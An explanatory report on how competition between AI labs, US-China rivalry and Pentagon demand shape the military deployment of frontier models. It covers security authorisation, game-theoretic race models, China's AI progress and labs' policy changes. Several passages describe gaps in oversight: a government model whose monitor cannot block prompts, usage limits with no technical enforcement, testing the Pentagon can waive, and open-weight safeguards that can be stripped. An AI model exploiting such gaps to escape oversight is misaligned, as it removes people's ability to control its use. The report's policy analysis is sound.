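# How competition and defence demand affect the speed at which AI labs and the Pentagon deploy risky AI

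## The labs, the Pentagon and the safeguards between them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, process thousands of documents and carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of American companies, the frontier labs, train the strongest of them and sell them to the public. Since 2024 these companies have also supplied the US Department of Defense, at first through intermediaries. By 2026 their models ran on classified networks and supported military operations. The executive branch has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, but this report uses its older nickname, the Pentagon.

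The arrangement worries many people who study AI safety. Labs compete with one another, the United States competes with China, and the military wants to deploy AI quickly. These pressures might bring risky capabilities into use sooner, and with less safety work, than any of the parties would choose alone. Risky capabilities are those that could cause severe harm through misuse, error or loss of human control, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to select targets. How justified the worry is depends on who does what between a model's release and its use by a soldier, and on who could prevent that use.

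### The parties

The four labs that matter most are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, now part of SpaceX, which makes Grok. In the summer of 2025, each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was then the only one of their models used on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), and it reached those networks through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

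Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, holds much of the authority on the Pentagon's side. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made him the department's sole chief technology officer in a memo of January 9, 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that the memo also disbanded three coordinating bodies and grouped the main innovation offices under Michael's lead. That group includes the Test Resource Management Center, so Michael is responsible both for fielding technology quickly and for part of the department's system for testing it.

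Michael also oversees the Pentagon's digital and AI office. In November 2026, after a presidential order on federal vocabulary, the Pentagon changed the office's name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, previously led Project Maven, an early military AI programme, and worked on national security at Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon says the new name changes none of the office's programmes. Outside experts interviewed for Vincent's (2026) *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* want the office to publish as much about its work as it did under the old name.

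Several companies operate between the AI labs and the military. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which combines military data for intelligence and targeting. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle provide computing infrastructure, as does Google, which is also an AI lab. A lab may therefore have little direct contact with the people who use its model.

### From public release to military use

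A lab normally trains a model, tests it under its safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them) and sells it to the public. A government version may follow. Claude Gov is the best documented example because Anthropic sued the government in 2026 over being excluded from defence work, and the technical details came out in court.

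Government versions exist partly because models refuse some requests, either because of their training or because of filters around them. Training that suits the public can hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases look much the same whoever asks them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified information and undergo the same safety testing as the company's other models.

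Security authorisation comes next. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules for commercial cloud services, and its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) divides approval into two steps. DISA first assesses a service and gives it a provisional authorisation, which covers only that service, not the whole company. An official on the military user's side must then accept the risk of the specific use and grant an "authority to operate", unless a department-wide one already exists. Both steps depend on the impact level, the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be.

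| Impact level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that supports military operations |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other customers |
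| 7 | Information above secret; a semi-official label |

DISA's guide has no level 7 and refers users with material above secret to the intelligence agencies' own cloud services. The Pentagon still uses the term "level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

The levels measure protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, not the quality of a model's judgement. A chatbot can clear level 5 and still invent facts, so news that a model has "cleared" a level is evidence of little beyond secure hosting.

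The process can be slow. Anthropic's clearance for top secret work took 18 months of vetting, and Claude gained authorisation for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. The Pentagon was still looking for a quicker route in late October 2026, when Michael asked an advisory board to study approvals for commercial AI on classified networks. One idea before the board is an authorisation that several parts of the military could share, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

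An authorised model then has to be built into software that people use. For unclassified work, that software is mostly GenAI.mil, a portal that has given Pentagon staff access to commercial models since December 2025. For classified work, it has often been Maven. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that in early 2026 Claude sat on top of existing programs, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. That set-up removes the risk of the model firing a weapon by mistake, but an officer could still act on a mistaken summary.

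A source close to Palantir told the magazine that exchanging one model for another is simple. The security reviews and the rebuilding of workflows take far longer. Operators also learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, and Kahn worried that after a switch they would watch for the old model's errors while the new one made different ones. Frequent replacement therefore creates a safety risk, even when each new model is better than the last.

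In February 2026, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude.

### Who controls each safeguard

Safeguards apply at several points on this path, and control over them passes from the lab to the Pentagon. The clearest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued that August in Anthropic's suit.

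The lab controls a model's training, which shapes what the model will refuse wherever it runs. Those refusals are not fully reliable, because language models can behave in ways their trainers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The lab also cannot adjust them after deployment. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon must then accept.

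Anthropic hands control of filters and monitoring to the government when it supplies Claude Gov. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic's systems monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The company would therefore have no technical means of finding out if an officer used Claude Gov for something it had forbidden.

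The usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a lab's model may not be used for, is negotiable. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found these limits "purely contractual", with no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to the principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the lab's policy prohibits it.

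The remaining safeguards are the Pentagon's own testing and the law. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but does not perform or supervise this testing. The Pentagon can also loosen the testing on its own. In a January 2026 speech published by the War Department, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "barriers" to AI and announced a team with power to waive requirements that are not in statute.

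The court relied for these facts on sworn statements from Anthropic and did not inspect any software. Anthropic had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, and it had made the same argument to an appeals court in April, in a filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the government had a strong reason to prove otherwise, because its case for excluding Anthropic had rested on the claim that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August it had backed away from that claim. This is good evidence about Claude Gov, though other labs may have built their systems differently.

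If the set-up is typical, a lab has most of its influence before it hands over a model, through how it trains the model and what contract it signs. Pressure from rivals or the Pentagon at that stage would do lasting damage, because the lab could not later make up for a weak contract term or a rushed test.

### Three races

People who talk about an "AI race" usually conflate three different contests. A race is worrying when each party moves faster or takes less care because it expects a rival to do so.

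The labs compete for customers, talent and the best model, and the Pentagon has an interest in keeping that competition open. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the industry's leader changes every month, perhaps every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either.

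The contest between the United States and China can lead a lab to give up revenue that would help it compete with rivals such as OpenAI. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it has argued for strict controls on chip exports.

The third contest is the Pentagon's effort to keep up with commercial releases. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, and complained about not being able to build agents on GenAI.mil. The War Department had announced in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official and the department probably mean different things by "agent". Either way, this frustration adds pressure for faster approval, even if no foreign army is ahead.

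The labs supply the Pentagon rather than compete with it in these races, but each could speed up the other. Frequent releases make an approved model look outdated and give officials a reason to shorten the approval process. When the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can favour the lab that delivers soonest or accepts the broadest terms.

Money alone is a weak explanation so far. The 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each, less than Anthropic says it gave up over China. However, the Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under its newer agreements for classified networks. Even without a military customer, the labs would have commercial reasons to release models quickly.

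### Demand, agreement and deployment

Evidence about the safeguards between the labs and the Pentagon can concern a demand, an agreed term or a deployment, and news coverage often treats evidence of one as proof of another.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of joining the GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Claude was never added to the portal, but it stayed in use on classified networks under terms agreed earlier.

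On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement was evidence that the Pentagon intended to deploy the models, but not that it had done so. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorisation to deploy.

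Even on unclassified systems the gap can last for months. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June 2026 OpenAI said it expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models went live on August 31 and quotes an official who described the department as "moving at wartime speed".

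Taking a model out of service is no quicker. Hegseth had said that the Pentagon would stop using Claude by the end of August 2026. In September Michael said that the move was about 90% complete and that all the Maven work had switched months before. An October BBC report, carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, seems to conflict with his account. An official told the BBC that use had now ended, but several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had remained in use until the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Those sources were anonymous and Michael spoke on the record, so the conflict is unresolved, and one official's statement is weak evidence of when a model entered or left service.

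## Why a race can reduce safety work, and whether China makes this one real

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, gives one explanation of how competition could make AI less safe. In formal models of a race, the risk depends on factors such as the number of rivals, how close they are and how much each dislikes losing. The Pentagon's main rival is China, so the models' relevance depends partly on how good Chinese AI is and how China's armed forces use it.

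### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

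A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each have an even chance of winning, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra disaster risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better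 by changing only its own choice. If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team's odds of winning have improved, because both have cut safety by the same amount.

In the paper's model, the equilibrium level of safety with n teams is s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them (e) rises. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable. Safety is also low when µ is low, because the teams' capabilities then differ little and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

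Knowing how close a rival is can lead the leading team to cut its precautions. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader has a safety level of s and a capability lead of Δ. The runner-up can overtake by setting its safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is above Δ/e, so the leader has to cut its safety to that level to stay ahead. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a narrow lead of 0.2 wins with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

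The table below applies the paper's formulas to races in which µ = 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If µ is high, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win, so the danger falls. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. When both µ and e are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

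Racing also harms the racers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a study of whether firms would promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, includes a formula for each team's expected payoff in the same model. For two teams with full enmity, full information and µ = 2, each team's expected payoff is about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the first column of the table, because nobody knew how hard the task was. Today's labs are probably closer to the last column. They release competing models every few weeks, and independent testers rank those models on common scales, although each lab can still keep its best work private.

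### Models with many rounds, and an experiment

Later models change who suffers when a team is careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds. Safe teams spend resources on precautions in each round, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains but no one else's. Caution therefore has a private reward that it lacked in the 2013 model, where everyone shared the disaster. The later model better fits a faulty product that embarrasses its maker, while the earlier one better fits an AI that escapes human control.

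*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders discover a team has neglected safety, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Information about how careful a team is can therefore make a race safer, because careless teams lose sales, even though information about how capable a rival is can make the race more dangerous.

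Secrecy is a poor remedy for the dangers of a race, even though the 2013 model seems to support it. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This matches the 2013 model's result for teams that know only their own capability. It also suggests that believing one is behind could affect behaviour as much as actually being behind. But players in an experiment risk little and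 have no safety team, board or regulator to answer to.

None of these models includes a powerful buyer. In them, the prize comes from the technology or from a market, and the teams alone decide how careful to be. At most, customers can reject a product once its faults are known. The Pentagon can do much more, since it chooses how many suppliers to have, writes contract terms and can punish a company that refuses them. It may also want fewer restrictions than the seller does, and none of the models covers that case.

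### An invented contract with a buyer

A simple example shows what a buyer changes. The numbers are invented, and the example concerns usage limits, not safety testing.

In a simple model, two labs compete for a contract worth 200, and the buyer prefers a supplier without usage limits. Each lab places a value of L on keeping its limits, which could reflect its principles, its reputation and the loyalty of its staff. If both labs keep their limits or both drop them, each expects to get 100 from the contract. If only one drops them, that lab gets the full 200. A lab that keeps its limits gets L whether or not it wins the contract.

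| Lab A's choice | Lab A's payoff if Lab B keeps its limits | Lab A's payoff if Lab B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep limits | 100 + L | L |
| Drop limits | 200 | 100 |

With L at 60, Lab A does better by dropping its limits whatever Lab B does. It gets 200 instead of 160 if B keeps its limits, and 100 instead of 60 if B drops them. The same is true for Lab B, so both drop their limits and get 100 each, though each would have got 160 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With L at 120, both labs keep their limits, because each gets 220 instead of 200 if the other keeps its limits, and 120 instead of 100 if the other drops them. A lab does better by keeping its limits when L is more than half the value of the contract, so a bigger contract puts more pressure on a lab that cares only moderately about its limits.

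If a lab that refuses alone also faces a penalty of 50, and L stays at 120, keeping the limits is still best when the other lab keeps them, since 220 beats 200. But a lab that holds out alone now gets 70, less than the 100 it would get by giving in. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both labs keep their limits and one in which both drop them. Holding out has the higher expected payoff only if a lab thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. A rumour that one lab is about to sign could therefore make both give in, even though neither lab's values have changed.

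The Pentagon imposed a real penalty of this general kind when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, though nobody can reliably quantify it.

A buyer can also reduce the pressure. If it promised each lab 100 regardless of the lab's terms, each would keep any limits it valued at all. Much of the pressure in this example therefore comes from the way the buyer awards work. A lone refusal is also weak evidence that one lab is more principled than the rest, because identical labs can make different choices. Suppose five identical labs value their limits at 60, there is no penalty, and those that drop their limits share the 200. Three will drop them and get about 67 each. The other two will keep theirs, because a fourth supplier would get only 50.

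Real labs have different values, and they negotiate many clauses instead of making a single choice. They also deal with the same buyer repeatedly, so a lab may concede on one contract to protect the next, or hold firm to build a reputation for doing so.

### How close China's models are

The race with China is the usual justification for pressuring labs. That justification depends on China being close enough for small delays to matter.

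The premise is largely true for models that anyone can test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best publicly available closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It used a common index of test scores and counted the days since a closed model had first reached the open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

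Other measures also put the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models with closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. One technology executive told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially". Raschka's figures do not support that, because the lag at release has gone up and down, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

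An overall score can also hide large differences between abilities. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, its hacking ability was far behind that of the best American models in a British test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party were more alarmed. They wrote in a joint report that the US could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American lab had reported that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. By the report's own dates, the lag was five months instead of six. The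 committees' stronger argument is that the Zhipu model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

These comparisons cover only released models. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes the same point about China. The real gap could therefore be wider or narrower.

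China's progress also comes partly from America's. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese military researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. To the extent that distillation works, releasing American models faster also speeds up China's progress, and preventing distillation might protect America's lead better than cutting a few weeks of testing would.

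### What China's armed forces are doing with AI

A good Chinese model is a military threat only if China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use it. Much of the public evidence on whether the PLA can do so comes from purchasing documents.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare and was particularly interested in finding American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to help commanders make decisions, which appeals to the PLA partly because it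 distrusts its own officers' judgement.

Many of the PLA's requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of wide experimentation, and as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. But the PLA's purchasing has obstacles too, since many of the requests were open only to companies at least three years old.

Requests from 2025 name specific models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August request for a system that would use DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models, to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths. In March, a unit in Anhui province had asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack". In May, a military laboratory had asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips, which the United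 States restricts, for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

A purchase request shows only what an army wants. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any of the requests led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Their documents also exclude classified work, which may include the most advanced projects. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but also that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. Their article argues for tighter chip controls, and its examples should be read with that in mind.

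The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that over six months in 2025, dozens of military procurement documents called for tools built on DeepSeek. The platform that carried them posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The foundation describes adoption as "nascent", with some pilots under way.

Some Chinese military experts have doubts about DeepSeek's models that Pentagon officials would recognise. They found that R1 was too big for small drones, while the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, including overly aggressive choices of targets. Others criticised tests whose samples were too small to support firm conclusions. Even institutes that favour DeepSeek want its benefits verified to military standards and want humans to keep authority. This evidence gives little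 support to the idea that an unscrupulous rival is racing ahead, though published caution may not reflect what units do in the field.

China's political system could also make its military AI less reliable. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, compares the PLA's growing use of AI with its loss of senior officers to purges. According to a summary in UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, Lim counted 45 articles in the PLA's newspaper in 2018 that affirmed a commander's right to make the final decision, and 153 in 2025. He also argues that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that an AI system given their reports would repeat the errors and make them seem objective.

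### A lead in models and a lead in use

The United States could therefore lead China in models but trail it in using them, or the reverse. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the American military will deploy AI better than China's. The two sides may also lead in different areas. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes China as behind overall, but one Taiwan-based analyst thinks it may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. The Decoder reports that the Georgetown researchers still see American advantages in computing power and operational experience, but think slow purchasing and disputes with companies such as Anthropic are eroding them.

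The distinction matters because China's best open model is about three months behind, while clearing a model for the Pentagon's most sensitive work can take more than a year. A lab that released a model three weeks earlier would shorten the total wait only slightly. If the Pentagon is too slow, it could save the most time in authorisation, contracting and integration, which happen after the lab's own safety tests.

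A slow approval process can make a lab's release date seem urgent, because each new model has to start the process again. That justifies fixing the approval process, but not shortening the tests that come before it.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's progress before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Many American officials concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. The Gaither Committee, an official panel, warned of growing danger the following month, and in 1958 intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

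The estimates were of what Soviet industry could build with a great effort, which it did not make. President Eisenhower doubted the alarm, but U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union and he could not publish what they had found. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and won the presidency in 1960. In March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up construction of Polaris missile submarines and double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. By that September, photographs from new spy satellites had led US intelligence to lower its estimates. A National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now think about four were in service, fewer than the United States had.

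The mistaken belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration expanded the missile force anyway. The Air Force, its contractors and many members of Congress wanted more missiles for their own reasons. Still, fear of falling behind had made expansion easy to justify and hard to oppose. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union then built a large missile force like the one Americans had imagined in 1957.

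The comparison with AI has limits. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure its performance, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, so China's strength in models is real. Its military use of them is much harder to observe. Procurement requests, like the estimates of the 1950s, concern what a rival may do and are weak evidence of what it has done. China has the same difficulty judging American military use of AI. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests aimed at countering what the PLA sees as American advantages, so each American announcement about speed may encourage another round of Chinese purchases.

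### Should the Pentagon hurry?

The best argument for speed is that fast deployment is risky but falling behind is worse. A team of Harvard students made this case in a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026). They argued that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later, because a decisive technological lead could settle a contest between great powers. On this view, the Pentagon's January 2026 order to deploy new models within 30 days is a calculated risk. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, drew a similar lesson from the success of Kimi K3 and said that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

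A more practical version of the argument concerns learning. Armies discover what AI is good for by using it, and a force that starts late will make its mistakes late, perhaps during a war. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of three to six months in models means little when armed forces need years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. This argument does not depend on China being ahead today. The PLA's short contracts support it, since they let China find out quickly what fails.

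The same article exaggerates when it claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States would first have to pass a bill. The Pentagon signed contracts with four labs in 2025 without a new law, and PLA experts are still arguing about whether DeepSeek is reliable enough.

Opponents of racing reply that moving faster does not necessarily make a country safer. The other Harvard team said that winning a race is not a strategy, because new technology improves security only when the right authorities, requirements and supply chains are in place. It added that more capable models also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and build biological or chemical weapons, so acceleration can create some of the threats it is supposed to counter.

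*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a deeper objection to the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does. The paper argues that this misdescribes the payoffs, because racing makes disaster more likely, may bring smaller benefits than supporters expect, and raises the chance that the opponent will race too. If that last point is right, a country cannot treat its rival's behaviour as fixed when it decides how fast to go. The missile gap is a historical example of the same mechanism, but whether China would slow down if the United States did is much less certain, and the procurement evidence does not settle it.

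Much of the disagreement depends on whether a lead of a few months could be decisive. In the 2013 model, such a lead is always decisive because the first team to finish takes the whole prize. If the first country to build a very powerful AI could use it to pull permanently ahead, then a 93-day gap is alarming and each week matters. Rushing would also be more dangerous, because only the winner's precautions would matter. If military advantage instead builds up over years of use, a country would lose very little of it by spending a few weeks on testing.

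The second description better fits the tools that the Pentagon has been buying, such as chatbots, analysis software and planning aids. Officers benefit from these tools by practising with them, and they lose trust in unreliable ones. That is a good reason for quick contracts, shared security approvals and small trials in which failure does little damage, but a much weaker reason for waiving tests. A commander who acts on a false summary is worse off than one who waited a month for a better tool, regardless of what China has deployed in the meantime.

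## How frontier labs took up military work, 2024 to 2025

At the end of 2023, four companies that would soon supply the Pentagon restricted military uses of their AI. OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their models, Anthropic banned weapons work and "battlefield management applications", and Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025 all four had loosened or dropped these limits, and by July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI held Pentagon contracts. It is unclear whether the Pentagon pushed the four companies to change their policies, because they did so before it had offered any of them a large contract for frontier AI.

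### The old rules and the new ones

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new policy, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". The policy still banned developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) describes the January revision only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance on particular services.

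OpenAI soon gave a second reason. Its spokesperson, who had first told The Intercept that a broad principle like "Don't harm others" was easy to grasp, added in a later email that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, said many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out projects they approved of. The second reason is more convincing, because OpenAI didn't need to delete the clearest phrase in its rules if it only wanted to make them clearer.

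Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, objected that the new wording emphasised legal compliance, even though much weapons work is legal. Two years later, the Pentagon asked every lab for the same standard.

In October 2024, on the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead in AI and promised to review each proposed security project. It still prohibited weapons development and harm to people. In a later, undated statement of principles, OpenAI says that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" and leaves room for offensive operations, as long as people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The company attributes the shift to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment.

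Anthropic had never banned military customers, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited using Claude to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons, and barred businesses from using Claude to track people, including for battlefield management. The *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, kept most of these restrictions but added that Anthropic's contracts with some governments could "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if the company judged the safeguards adequate.

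The first exception was for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic said it wanted to enable beneficial uses by selected agencies, such as warning of military activity early enough that diplomats might prevent it. The bans on weapons design and use, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Unusually for a lab, Anthropic tied military access to the results of its safety tests by limiting the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, the grade its safety framework gave to models it did not consider seriously dangerous.

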